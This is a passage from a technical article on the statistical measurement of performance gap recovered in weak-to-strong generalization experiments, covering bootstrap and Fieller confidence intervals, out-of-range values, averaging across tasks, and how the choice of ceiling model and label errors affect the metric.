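A bootstrap estimates the error without requiring the experimenter to work out each variance and covariance. It treats the available data as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from it. For PGR, the procedure is:

1. Draw test items at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original test. If several items come from one question or passage, draw them as a group.
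2. Draw training runs at random, also with replacement. If each supervisor trained its own student, keep the two together.
3. Calculate W, S and C on the same drawn items, averaging over the drawn runs, and compute PGR from these averages.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and look at the spread of the results.

This is a paired bootstrap because all three models get the same items in every round. Drawing items separately for each model would discard the correlation between their scores and inflate the error again. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) groups paraphrases of the same question, as in the first step, because they are not independent.

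With few training runs, the bootstrap underestimates the seed noise. Resampling from k runs gives, on average, only (k − 1)/k of the true variance, or two thirds of it with three runs. The bootstrap also can't account for kinds of runs that didn't occur among those three.

### Where the first-order formula fails

The first-order formula assumes that the measured gap is close to the true one. With 1,000 items, accuracies near 80% and independent errors, the standard error of the gap is √2 × 1.26, or about 1.8 percentage points. If the true gap is 2 points, the measured gap could easily be 0.5, which makes PGR four times too large, or −0.5, which reverses its sign. The formula still gives a 95% interval of −1.02 to 2.02 for a measured PGR of 0.5, even though its assumption may not hold.

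Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios* that a ratio with a normally distributed denominator has no mean or variance, because occasional denominators near zero produce enormous results. In the extreme case, where the numerator and denominator are independent and both centred on zero, the average of many such ratios is no more informative than a single one. PGR is a less extreme case, but averaging it over tasks with small gaps can cause the same problem.

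Fieller's method, which dates from the 1940s, avoids dividing by the noisy gap. Take any candidate value p for the true PGR. If p is correct, then

S − W − p(C − W)

is zero on average. The experimenter calculates this quantity from the measured scores and divides it by its standard error. If the result lies between −1.96 and 1.96, the data are compatible with p. The 95% confidence set contains every p that passes this test.

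When p is very large, the quantity is approximately −p × G, and its standard error is approximately p times the standard error of G. Dividing the first by the second cancels p and leaves the gap divided by its own standard error. So if the measured gap is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero, the confidence set includes arbitrarily large positive and negative values of PGR.

These are the intervals for a measured PGR of 0.5 in the illustration with 1,000 items:

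| Gap | Correlation between scores | First-order 95% interval | Fieller's 95% set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 2 points | 0.75 | −0.26 to 1.26 | −1.08 to 2.08 |
| 2 points | 0 | −1.02 to 2.02 | every value |

At a 20-point gap, Fieller's interval and the first-order interval agree to two decimal places. At a 2-point gap with strongly correlated scores, the gap is barely significantly different from zero, and Fieller's interval is about twice as wide as the first-order one. At the same gap with independent errors, the gap is 1.1 standard errors from zero, and the data don't rule out any value of PGR.

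Fieller's method can also give a set with a hole in the middle. Suppose the errors are independent and the measured gap is 2 points, but the student beat its supervisor by 6. The set then contains all values below −2.54 or above 1.13. It has two parts because the true gap could be slightly above zero, which would make PGR large and positive, or slightly below zero, which would make it large and negative. The data can't determine the gap's sign, but they exclude PGR values between −2.54 and 1.13.

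According to *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007), several statisticians have shown that any method that always gives two finite limits can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount. The ordinary bootstrap has this problem if the experimenter takes the middle 95% of the resampled PGRs as the interval. Franz describes a modified bootstrap that avoids it by resampling Fieller's test statistic instead of the ratio and using the results to replace the cut-offs of −1.96 and 1.96.

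Franz also warns that treating a noisy denominator as if it had no variance can make confidence limits much too narrow. Error bars that include only the student's seeds leave out the variance in the gap. This matters little when the gap is 21 points, as on the science questions, but it can make the error bars badly misleading when the gap is only a few points.

### Choosing a large enough gap

The gap G must be large relative to its own standard error, so no fixed number of points is large enough in every case. If P is near 0.5 and the scores have similar variances and correlations, the standard error of P is about 0.87 times the standard error of G divided by G. Keeping the standard error of P below 0.1 then requires a gap of about nine standard errors. With a gap of two standard errors, Fieller's interval has finite limits, but the standard error of P is above 0.4.

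Researchers have handled this informally. EleutherAI left out the four datasets with almost no gap and also cut off some extremely low PGRs in one graph of results for probes of the strong model. Before running their experiments, Wen and colleagues chose a pair of models partly because there was a substantial performance gap between them.

Choosing models or tasks in advance is safer than dropping results afterwards. Franz points out that if researchers report a ratio only when its confidence interval is finite, the published intervals can contain the true value far less than 95% of the time. This happens because, when the true gap is small, the reported cases are those in which chance made it look large. An experimenter can avoid this by measuring the gap on a separate set of items, then running the main test only on tasks where that gap is large enough.

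OpenAI's released code comes with similar advice. Burns and colleagues warn that the code is not well tested and does not use exactly the paper's settings, but say that it gives qualitatively similar results with "large model size gaps and multiple seeds". Averaging over seeds reduces the variance in the numerator of the error formula. A larger difference in size usually increases G, but the four excluded datasets had almost no gap even though EleutherAI's strong model was 16 times the size of its weak one.

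## What do values outside 0 to 1 mean, and how should PGR be averaged?

Burns et al. and Dong et al. both expect a student to score between its supervisor and its ceiling, which would keep PGR between 0 and 1. The formula allows values outside that range, and published values run from below −2 to above 1.2. Many of the values outside 0 to 1 result from a small gap between supervisor and ceiling, and results with such small gaps can dominate an average.

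### How to read a value outside the range

The meaning of a PGR depends on the sign of the gap as well as on the student's score. These illustrations cover the possible cases:

| W | S | C | PGR | Where the student stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 56 | 80 | −0.2 | below its supervisor |
| 60 | 84 | 80 | 1.2 | above its ceiling |
| 80 | 83 | 80 | undefined | above both |
| 82 | 78 | 80 | 2 | below both |
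| 82 | 81 | 80 | 0.5 | below its supervisor, above its ceiling |
| 82 | 84 | 80 | −1 | above both |

With a positive gap, a negative PGR means the student is worse than its supervisor, and a PGR above 1 means it beat the ceiling. The size of the excess comes from rearranging the formula:

P − 1 = (S − C) / G

A PGR of 1.2 means that the student beats the ceiling by a fifth of the gap, or 4 points when the gap is 20.

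When the supervisor and the ceiling have the same score, PGR is undefined because the formula divides by zero. When the supervisor scores higher than the ceiling, the gap is negative, so better students get lower PGRs. If the supervisor scores 82 and the ceiling scores 80, each extra point the student scores lowers PGR by 0.5, so a student at 78 gets 2 and a student at 84 gets −1. A student at 81 gets 0.5, which is the hardest case to spot because it looks like an ordinary result. Readers need all three raw scores to see that this student scored below its supervisor.

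Extreme values are more often negative when the supervisor is already accurate. If W is 90 and C is 95, a perfect student gets a PGR of 2, while a student guessing at random on a balanced yes-or-no test gets −8.

### Students that do worse than their supervisors

Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, report several large negative values. They trained four pairs of openly released models on four datasets: HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending for a passage), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), the common-sense part of ETHICS (judging whether an action is acceptable) and GSM8K (grade-school maths problems). Two of their students have almost the same PGR:

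| Supervisor and student | Dataset | W | S | C | PGR as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B | ETHICS | 79.0 | 60.5 | 86.5 | −2.44 |
| Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 11.6 | 9.2 | 12.6 | −2.43 |

The ETHICS student scored 18.5 points below its supervisor, so training on weak labels went badly wrong. The GSM8K student scored only 2.4 points below its supervisor, but its PGR is just as low because the gap between the supervisor and the strong ceiling is a single point, or about 13 of the 1,319 test problems. When the training method gave more weight to labels the supervisor repeated consistently, the same model scored 12.4% on GSM8K, with a PGR of 0.85. Accuracy rose by 3.2 points, and PGR rose by nearly 3.3.

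A negative PGR means the student did worse than its supervisor, but its size depends on both how much worse the student did and how small the gap was between the supervisor and the strong ceiling. Papers should therefore report the absolute gain alongside a negative PGR.

### Students that beat the ceiling

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, report PGRs above 100% on maths problems. In the first stage of their method, the weak supervisor answers every training question ten times, and the researchers finetune the strong model only on questions where the most common answer reaches a chosen share of the ten. In the second stage, the finetuned model answers the discarded questions, the researchers filter its answers in the same way, and they train a fresh copy of the strong model on both filtered sets.

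The supervisors were Llama 3 8B Instruct and DeepSeek 7B Chat, two models that their developers had already trained as assistants. The strong models were Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek 67B. These are the best results on GSM8K and on a 500-problem subset of MATH, a collection of harder competition problems, along with a check on the full MATH test:

| Models | Test | W | S | C | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
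| Llama 3 | GSM8K | 74.8 | 81.50 | 80.36 | 120.5% |
| Llama 3 | MATH, 500 problems | 23.8 | 35.2 | 33.2 | 121.3% |
| DeepSeek | GSM8K | 48.36 | 72.94 | 75.66 | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek | MATH, 500 problems | 11.4 | 21.8 | 19.6 | 126.8% |
| DeepSeek | MATH, full test | 9.34 | 20.90 | 20.12 | 107.2% |

A student can beat its ceiling because the ceiling is the result of one way of training the model, not a limit on what the model can do. But the leads here are small. The Llama 3 student solved about 15 more of the 1,319 GSM8K problems than its ceiling did, and the two students on the MATH subset solved 10 and 11 more of the 500 problems. Each lead is about one standard error of a single score.

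These are also the best of many attempts, since Shi and colleagues tried a range of filtering thresholds and highlighted the highest scores. On GSM8K, they trained 16 versions of the two-stage Llama 3 student, and 10 beat the ceiling. One lucky pick is unlikely to explain that, but the median of the 16 is only about 104%. The results are good evidence that the method brought the student up to its ceiling, but much weaker evidence that the student exceeded it.

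Shi and colleagues recognised that 500 problems might be too few when the gap is small, so they also tested ten versions of the two-stage DeepSeek student on the original MATH test of 5,000 problems. Six of the ten had a PGR above 100% on the smaller test, but only three did on the larger one. Shi and colleagues attribute the lower values to the supervisor's lower score on the full test, but this explains only part of the best student's drop from 127% to 107%. If only W had changed, from 11.4 to 9.34, the student's PGR would have fallen to 121%. It fell further mainly because the student's lead over the ceiling shrank from 2.2 points to 0.8.

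The same experiments produced a negative PGR. When the researchers kept only the MATH questions on which all ten of the supervisor's answers agreed, the first-stage Llama 3 student scored 22.6%, 1.2 points below its supervisor, for a PGR of −12.8%. Stricter filtering made the labels more accurate but also removed the hard questions. Average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and Shi and colleagues think the student needed the harder questions to improve.

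The sign of the PGR can also help catch misprints. The main text of the paper gives the accuracy of plain weak-to-strong training for Llama 3 on MATH as 18.2%, with a PGR of 36.17%. Both can't be right, because the gap is positive and 18.2% is below the supervisor's 23.8%, so the PGR would be negative. The appendix gives the accuracy as 27.2%, which fits the PGR.

### When there is no gap or the gap is reversed

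When Guo and Yang used Mistral 7B to supervise Llama 3 8B, the supervisor beat the ceiling on two datasets, by 89.4% to 89.1% on HellaSwag and by 89.4% to 86.5% on ETHICS. They treat PGR as invalid in such cases, so they print a dash in its place and give only the accuracies.

Putting those accuracies into the formula shows why a dash is better than a number. The table includes students from plain training and from Guo and Yang's filtering method, which asks the supervisor each question in several forms and keeps the half with the most consistent answers.

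| Dataset | W | C | Plain student | Formula gives | Filtered student | Formula gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 89.4 | 89.1 | 86.6 | 9.3 | 90.0 | −2.0 |
| ETHICS | 89.4 | 86.5 | 66.9 | 7.8 | 85.9 | 1.2 |

On HellaSwag, the filtered student scored above both its supervisor and its ceiling but would get a PGR of −2.0, while the plain student scored below both and would get 9.3. On ETHICS, the filtered student scored below both models, but its PGR would be above 1, which would normally mean that it had beaten its ceiling.

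However, the dash can hide a large loss from a reader who looks only at the PGR column. The plain ETHICS student scored 22.5 points below its supervisor, the largest loss among all the plain students. A reversed gap means there was no ability to recover by this measure, but the student can still score below its supervisor. The absolute gain remains meaningful here and can replace the dash.

All three models scored above 0.999 ROC AUC on the four of 25 datasets that EleutherAI left out, so the gap was less than 0.001 in either direction. If the scores were 0.9994 for W, 0.9990 for S and 0.9996 for C, for example, PGR would be −2, even though all three models are nearly perfect. Leaving these datasets out hides much less than the dash in Guo and Yang's ETHICS result, because no student did badly on them.

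### Mean, median and pooled ratio

Most experiments cover several tasks, and researchers usually want one figure for all of them. Three invented tasks are enough to show how much the choice of average matters:

| Task | W | S | C | Absolute gain | Gap | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 70 | 78 | 90 | 8 | 20 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 80 | 79 | 81 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The mean PGR is about −0.03, the median is 0.4, and the total gain divided by the total gap is 17/41, or about 0.41.

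Judging by the mean, weak supervision seems to have achieved nothing. The mean gives each task's PGR equal weight, but a point of accuracy moves PGR by 1 on task 3 and by only 0.05 on either of the other tasks. The one-point loss on task 3 cancels gains totaling 18 points on the other two tasks. If the student had scored 82 on task 3 instead of 79, the mean would have been 0.97, and a reader would conclude that weak labels work almost as well as correct ones. Task 3, which has the most influence on the mean, also has the noisiest PGR, as the error formula in the previous section implies.

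The median is much more stable, but it ignores how bad the worst results are. The median would still be 0.4 if the student had dropped to 50% on task 3, a loss of 30 points. On a larger set of tasks, a method could severely harm the student's performance on almost half of them without making the median negative.

Dividing the total gain by the total gap gives a pooled ratio, which equals the PGR computed from the average W, S and C. It also equals the average of the individual PGRs weighted by their gaps, so tasks 1 and 2 each count 20 times as much as task 3. This weighting limits the noise, but it makes a consistent failure on tasks with small gaps easy to miss, and a single task with a very large gap can dominate the result.

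Pooling also requires the tasks to have comparable scores, so accuracy and ROC AUC cannot sensibly be added together. Even if every task uses accuracy, correcting for guessing can change the pooled ratio when some tasks have two possible answers and others have four, because the correction stretches their scores by different amounts. It does not change the PGR of any individual task.

The choice matters just as much with real results. Guo and Yang give a PGR for 14 combinations of models and dataset, and their published figures produce these summaries:

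| Summary of the 14 results | Plain training | With filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.38 | 0.27 |
| Median | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Pooled ratio | −0.11 | 0.37 |
| Mean after clipping to 0–1 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Plain training looks harmful by the mean and the pooled ratio but mildly useful by the median. Nine of the 14 plain students beat their supervisors, which keeps the median positive, while three PGRs below −2 pull down the mean. Filtering improves every summary, but it raises the mean more than seven times as much as the median because it mainly prevented the worst failures. The median shows how a typical student did, but a reader worried about failures needs to see the low values themselves.

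Including the two tasks with reversed gaps would have made the mean misleading. The plain students did worse than their supervisors on both tasks, but their values of 9.3 and 7.8 would have raised the mean from −0.38 to about 0.7. The pooled ratio avoids this problem because it adds up the gains and gaps before dividing. With these two tasks included, it falls to −0.34 for plain training and is 0.36 with filtering.

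For their main language results, Burns and colleagues took the median over 22 tasks for each pairing of supervisor and student, separately for accuracy and for PGR. The median accuracy and the median PGR can come from different tasks, so a reader can't calculate the median PGR from the accuracies in the graph beside it. The rise from about 25% to nearly 80% with the confidence loss is a difference between two medians, so the median of the per-task improvements could be larger or smaller.

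Burns and colleagues also published accuracy graphs for all 22 datasets, which they numbered rather than named for confidentiality. The graphs show variation that the median leaves out. The confidence loss recovered almost the full gap on many datasets, but on some it made little difference or lowered performance. Elsewhere, they took medians over pairings of models as well as over tasks. In one graph of these medians, the error bars are standard errors of the mean, which don't directly measure the uncertainty in the medians.

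### Averaging over several supervisors

A different kind of average is necessary when one student learns from several supervisors, because there is no single W. Cui and colleagues calculated PGR against each supervisor in turn and took the mean. All of these PGRs have the same S and C, which gives a simple formula for the result:

average PGR = 1 − (C − S) / H

Here H is the harmonic mean of the gaps, which is the number of supervisors divided by the sum of 1/G. Small gaps lower H, so the best supervisors have the most influence on the average.

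The average PGR can be positive even when the student does worse than its best supervisor, as happened with one of Cui and colleagues' slot-filling students. Its five supervisors had F1 scores of 0.651, 0.660, 0.665, 0.676 and 0.680, and the ceiling was 0.748. The student learned from labels that the supervisors had chosen jointly, and it scored 0.671. Cui and colleagues report an average PGR of 0.037, which looks like a slight improvement on the supervisors. But two of the supervisors beat the student, and its PGR against the best one is −0.13. Anyone who could identify that supervisor would get better results by using it directly.

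The problem is much smaller when the gaps are large. On the science questions, the best student had an average PGR of 0.828 and a PGR of 0.81 against the best supervisor. Reporting both would let readers see whether combining supervisors produced a student better than all of them.

### Clipping and dropping results

Researchers can avoid extreme values by clipping, which replaces every negative PGR with 0 and every value above 1 with 1. This keeps a task with a small gap from dominating the mean, but it erases real differences. When Llama 2 7B supervised Llama 2 13B on ETHICS, Guo and Yang's plain student scored 67.2% and the filtered one 76.5%. Both were below the supervisor's 79.0%, so clipping would give both a PGR of 0 and hide the 9.3-point difference.

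Clipping also biases the average. Suppose a student has the same true accuracy as its supervisor, the gap is 5 points, and the test has 1,000 items with all accuracies near 80%. If the errors are independent, the measured PGR has a standard error of about 0.36. It is negative half the time, and after clipping it averages about 0.14. A method that does nothing would therefore appear to recover 14% of the gap, and averaging over more tasks of this kind would not remove the bias. For a student with the same true accuracy as its ceiling, clipping lowers the average to about 0.86.

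Leaving values off a graph can have a similar effect. The probes that EleutherAI trained on the strong model with weak labels did poorly on many datasets but occasionally beat the strong student. EleutherAI says in the text that its graph of these results omits some extremely low PGRs, but a reader who estimates the average from the graph will still overestimate it, because all the missing points are at the bottom.

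Dropping tasks with a small gap seems safer because the rule doesn't mention the student. The measured gap, however, contains the same errors in W and C as the PGR. Suppose the true scores of the supervisor and the student are both 80 and the ceiling's is 84, so the true PGR is 0. These are two possible measurements:

| Measured W | Measured S | Measured C | Measured gap | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
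| 79 | 80 | 85 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 81 | 80 | 83 | 2 | −0.50 |

A rule that drops gaps below 3 points keeps the positive PGR and discards the negative one. If the student's true and measured scores were 84 instead, level with the ceiling, the PGRs would be 0.83 and 1.50, and the rule would keep only the 0.83. Selecting tasks by their measured gap therefore tends to pull PGR towards 0.5. Measuring the gap on separate test items avoids this bias. Researchers who drop tasks can also list the raw scores for those tasks, so readers can check whether any student did badly on them.

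### Reporting a comparison across tasks

EleutherAI's evaluation of the confidence loss is a good example of how to report results that vary between tasks. Alongside the 16 wins on 21 datasets, EleutherAI reported two tests that account for the size of the differences. A one-sided paired t-test of the average improvement gave p = .135. A one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and is less sensitive to extreme values, gave p = .079.

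The number of wins alone would have been misleading. If the two methods were equally likely to win on each dataset and the datasets were independent, at least 16 wins out of 21 would occur only about 1.3% of the time, which most researchers would call significant. The weaker Wilcoxon result (p = .079) implies that the five losses were larger than most of the wins. Ranked by size from 1 (smallest) to 21 (largest), the losses must have averaged about 15 to give that p-value, compared with 11 for typical results.

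So the method helped a little on most datasets and hurt more on a few. EleutherAI concluded that it may improve or harm performance on a particular dataset, and that evidence that it helps on a typical one is weak.

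## How much does PGR depend on the ceiling?

PGR depends on how the experimenter trained the strong ceiling. The ceiling, C, is the score of one copy of the strong model after one round of finetuning, with a particular number of correct labels and particular settings. Different training might have brought out more or less of the model's ability, so C only estimates what the model can do. If a supervisor scores 60 and its student scores 75, PGR is 1.0 with a ceiling of 75, 0.75 with a ceiling of 80 and 0.5 with a ceiling of 90, even though the student is equally good in all three cases.

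### The effect of a wrong ceiling

If the measured ceiling is d points too low, the measured gap is G − d, and

measured P = P × G / (G − d)

If the true PGR is 0.50, a ceiling that is 2 points too low raises the result to 0.56 when the gap is 20 points and to 1.0 when the gap is 4 points. A ceiling that is 2 points too high changes the result less, lowering it to 0.45 and 0.33 respectively.

The factor G / (G − d) doesn't contain the student's score, so an error in the ceiling multiplies the PGR of every student with the same supervisor and ceiling by the same number. Their ranking stays the same. When the supervisors differ, the gaps differ too, and the ranking can change.

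Results in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* show how small an error would be enough. The paper pairs one strong model, Qwen-14B, with two supervisors, GPT-2 and the more accurate Qwen-1.8B. A classifier predicts which questions the strong model can already answer. The strong model then trains on its own answers to those questions and on refined weak labels for the rest. On SciQ, a set of science questions, both pairs have the same ceiling of 93.4%. The table gives the reported PGRs and what they would be with other ceilings.

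| Supervisor | W | S | C = 91.4 | C = 93.4 (reported) | C = 95.4 | C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64.7 | 83.3 | 69.7% | 64.8% | 60.6% | 52.7% |
| Qwen-1.8B | 83.8 | 90.6 | 89.5% | 70.8% | 58.6% | 42.0% |

With the reported ceiling, the student of Qwen-1.8B has a higher PGR than the student of GPT-2. If the ceiling were above about 94.8%, 1.4 points higher than reported, the order would reverse. Nobody has shown that better training would raise the ceiling that much, but the researchers used the default settings of OpenAI's released code, and a comment in that code describes the learning rates as "not particularly tuned".

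C is more likely to underestimate the strong model's ability than to overestimate it. Apart from chance errors, the strong model can do at least as well as the ceiling model's score, and a better training recipe could only raise that score. So when a student beats its supervisor, the reported PGR tends to overstate the share of the available ability that weak labels brought out. Using a perfect score as the ceiling gives a lower limit on that share, provided the test labels are right. On SciQ, the share is between 53% and 65% with GPT-2 as the supervisor and between 42% and 71% with Qwen-1.8B, where the range is wider because the gap between supervisor and ceiling is smaller.

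### Choosing the training recipe

How to train the ceiling depends on what the PGR is meant to measure. To isolate the effect of wrong labels, the experimenter should train the ceiling on the same questions and with the same settings as the student. To measure how much of the model's ability the weak labels brought out, the experimenter should use whatever training gets the highest score from correct labels. Burns et al. describe the ceiling as everything the strong model knows, which implies the best possible training. Their released code is closer to matched training, since by default the student and the ceiling have the same learning rate and make the same number of passes through the data.

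More correct labels usually raise C. In the ImageNet experiment, the ceiling probes learned 1,000 categories from 40,000 images, about 40 per category, and more images would probably have improved them. Extra data also changes what the student learns. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, plain finetuning should teach the student to imitate its supervisor perfectly, which would give a PGR of 0. A larger training set can therefore lower PGR both by raising the ceiling and by making the student imitate its supervisor more closely.

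Burns and colleagues don't specify which half of each language dataset they used to train the ceiling, and two scripts in their released code use different halves. The original script uses the second half, which the supervisor labelled for the student, so the student and the ceiling see the same questions and only the labels differ. A later script trains each model once on the correct labels of the first half, then uses it as a supervisor in some pairings and as a ceiling in others. This avoids training the same model twice, but the student and the ceiling learn from different questions.

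Because the split is random and the halves are equal, neither arrangement should favour the ceiling on average. The later one adds some noise, since one half may contain more useful examples. A larger source of noise is the original script's default test set, which has only 200 items. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 2.8 points, so chance alone could easily put the ceiling 2 points too low. The later script uses up to 10,000 test items.

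Using the same settings for both models can still bias the comparison. A short training run can help the student by ending before it learns the supervisor's mistakes, while leaving the ceiling model undertrained. If the experimenter tunes the shared settings only on the student, C will tend to be too low and PGR too high. In 2023, Burns and colleagues found that larger models did worse than smaller ones on some language datasets, even when trained on correct labels. A larger model from the same family probably doesn't know less about the task, so the training may have left some of its ability unused and set the ceiling too low.

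A second set of ImageNet results shows how much PGR can vary between runs of what is nominally the same experiment. With the released code, Burns and colleagues obtained these accuracies, which they warn may not reproduce exactly:

| Strong model | Source | W | S | C | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | paper | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 58% |
| ResNet-50 | released code | 56.6 | 61.9 | 64.5 | 67% |
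| ViT-B/8 | paper | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 42% |
| ViT-B/8 | released code | 56.6 | 66.6 | 74.0 | 57% |

Most of the difference comes from the students, but the 0.8-point rise in the ResNet-50 ceiling would by itself have lowered the PGR from 58% to 52%.

The student and the ceiling need different rules for early stopping. Choosing the student's checkpoint using ground-truth labels is cheating because the student is supposed to have only weak labels. The ceiling trains on correct labels, so the experimenter can use some of them to choose its checkpoint, as long as they aren't from the test set. Taking the student's best checkpoint and the ceiling's last one would inflate PGR.

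### Finetuning, prompting and probing

The experimenter could also set the ceiling by prompting the strong model instead of finetuning it. On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared finetuning on correct labels with zero-shot prompting and with 5-shot prompting, which places five correctly labelled examples in the prompt. Prompting did poorly for most model sizes but improved sharply with size, and for the largest models 5-shot prompting was competitive with finetuning on many tasks. A prompted ceiling would be far too low for small models but might be reasonable for the largest ones. With prompted ceilings, a plot of PGR against student size would reflect changes in how well prompting works as well as changes in the students.

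Linear probes give a lower ceiling in the same way. On one subset of tasks, probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% and full finetuning averaged 82%. A hypothetical supervisor at 65% and student at 70% would have a PGR of 0.71 with the probe as the ceiling and 0.29 with the finetuned model. Burns and colleagues reached 78% by finetuning before probing, so the strong model could do more than a probe on its original representations showed.

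When the student is also a probe, as on ImageNet, a probe ceiling allows a fair comparison of weak labels with ground-truth labels. PGR then measures how much of the ability a probe can reach is recovered with weak labels, but the strong model may have further ability that only full finetuning would bring out.

### Errors in the ground truth

The labels that count as correct may contain errors. This matters little for chess puzzles, which come with the best move, but more for reward modelling, where the "correct" reply is the one a human rater preferred. Raters make mistakes, and two of them may reasonably disagree.

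Random errors in the test labels do not bias PGR. Suppose a share e of the labels on a yes-or-no test is wrong, with no relation to the models' answers. A model whose true accuracy is a then has an expected score of

e + (1 − 2e)a

because it gets credit for a right answer when the label is right and for a wrong answer when the label is wrong. This is a linear rescaling, which leaves PGR unchanged. If the true accuracies are 60%, 75% and 90% and a tenth of the labels are wrong, the expected scores are 58%, 70% and 82%, and PGR is 0.50 either way. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 24, however, so the experimenter needs over half as many test items again for the same precision.

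Errors with a pattern can bias PGR badly because the ceiling can learn the pattern. In this illustration, raters judge 1,000 pairs of replies and choose the worse reply in 100 of them because it is longer:

| Model | Agrees with raters on the 900 sound labels | Agrees with raters on the 100 wrong labels | Score against raters | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 600 | 60 | 66% | 64% |
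| Student | 680 | 50 | 73% | 73% |
| Ceiling | 720 | 80 | 80% | 74% |

The student's PGR is 7/14, or 0.50, when scored against the raters, and 9/10, or 0.90, when scored against the better replies. The ceiling learned directly from the raters, so it picked up their preference for length, which raised its score against them. The student learned from the supervisor's predictions and picked up less of that preference, so it lost points on the same test.

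Errors in the training labels can have the opposite effect. If they make the ceiling model less accurate, C falls and PGR rises. The low PGRs on OpenAI's reward-modelling task could therefore understate or overstate how well the students learned to recognise good replies, and the published scores aren't enough to tell which.

### The adjusted ceiling in reward modelling

In one reward-modelling experiment, Burns and colleagues deliberately changed the ceiling. Before training the strong model on weak labels, they finetuned it to predict the text of the conversations and candidate replies in their ChatGPT comparison data, ignoring the human preferences. This was meant to make the task more prominent in the model's internal representations. The text included the replies that raters had ranked worst, so this step should not reveal which replies they preferred. Burns and colleagues acknowledge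 that some information may still leak, because humans or stronger models may have written some of the replies.

The extra step improved both the students and the models trained on the real preferences, so the team trained a new ceiling model with the same step. Even against this higher ceiling, PGR rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points.

An illustration shows what the choice of ceiling changes. Suppose the extra step adds 2 points to every model that gets it:

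| Which models get the extra step | W | S | C | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 61 | 70 | 0.10 |
| Student only (old ceiling) | 60 | 63 | 70 | 0.30 |
| Student and ceiling (adjusted ceiling) | 60 | 63 | 72 | 0.25 |
| All three | 62 | 63 | 72 | 0.10 |

With the old ceiling, PGR would have measured how close training on weak labels with the extra step comes to training on correct labels without the extra step. This might interest a developer who has a reward model trained on correct labels and wants to match it more cheaply. But it attributes to weak supervision an improvement that the extra step would also have produced with correct labels. If the extra step helped enough, this PGR could exceed 1 while the student remained far below the new ceiling.

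The adjusted ceiling doesn't fully solve the problem. In the illustration, the student and the ceiling both gain 2 points, yet PGR rises from 0.10 to 0.25 because the supervisor stays at 60. At a PGR of 0.10, PGR rises whenever the student gains more than a tenth of a point for each point the ceiling gains. A step that helps every strong model equally, whatever labels the model learns from, could therefore raise PGR.

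Burns and colleagues also ran a version in which the supervisors had the extra step, and PGR improved. PGR would have stayed the same, as in the last row, if the step had added the same number of points to all three models. The improvement is therefore better evidence that the step made weak supervision itself more effective, though the supervisors' labels may also have improved. When the team also used ground truth to choose when to stop training, PGR reached about 30% to 40%, close to the chess and language results. They present this as an indication of what better stopping rules might achieve, because a real weak supervisor would not have the correct labels.

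The SciQ results in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* raise a similar issue. The student also trains on a second task, predicting whether the strong model can answer a question, which uses correct answers from another dataset. The ceiling is the strong model finetuned on ground truth with the default settings. If training on the second task raised this ceiling by one point, PGR would fall from 70.8% to 64.2%.

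### Combining what the two models know

A student may outperform even a well-tuned ceiling, because the supervisor may be right about some questions that the ceiling gets wrong. The way the data is split can cause this. In OpenAI's original script, the supervisor learns from correct labels that the ceiling never sees, and its predictions can pass some of that information to the student. The supervisor and the ceiling may also have learned different things in pretraining.

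In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues call this complementary knowledge. They sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling had answered them correctly. On questions that only the ceiling got right, the students answered 71.9% correctly on average, which the researchers attribute to the strong model's own abilities. On questions that only the supervisor got right, the students answered 42.2% correctly, which the researchers attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor.

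They therefore propose a higher ceiling that combines the two models, so that a question counts as answerable if either gets it right. These are the averages over 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student | 82.5% |
| Ceiling trained on ground truth | 86.3% |
| Combined ceiling | 89.2% |

With the combined ceiling, the PGR calculated from these averages falls from 46% to 33%.

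The averages also give a rough idea of how much each kind of knowledge contributed. Only the supervisor was right on about 2.9% of the questions (89.2 − 86.3), and the students got 42.2% of those right, which accounts for about 1.2 points of accuracy. Only the ceiling was right on about 10% (89.2 − 79.2), and the students got 71.9% of those right, which accounts for about 7.2 points. So the strong model's knowledge accounted for most of these correct answers, as Burns et al. had assumed, but the supervisors' contribution was not negligible.

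The 42.2% could have sources other than complementary knowledge, although Goel and colleagues argue that it can't. Two copies of a strong model trained with different seeds will disagree on some questions, and when they disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right. The strong model may also have answered correctly before finetuning on ground truth changed its answer. A good baseline would be how often a second ceiling, trained with another seed, gets the same questions right.

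The combined ceiling also gives credit for lucky guesses. If two models guess independently on a balanced yes-or-no test, each scores 50%, but at least one is right on 75% of the questions. A student choosing between their answers could reach 75% only by picking the correct one every time they disagree. The combined ceiling is useful as a generous estimate of what the student might learn from both models, but it is not a strict upper bound, because a student can be right where both models are wrong. The usual ceiling remains better for comparing weak labels with correct ones, and it allows for the PGRs above 1 that some researchers have reported.

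### When nobody can supply correct labels

A more basic limit is that PGR cannot be measured on the tasks that motivate weak-to-strong research, such as judging code too complex for any human to check. Nobody can supply correct labels for these tasks, so an experimenter could not train the ceiling or score any of the three models, and C would be unknown.

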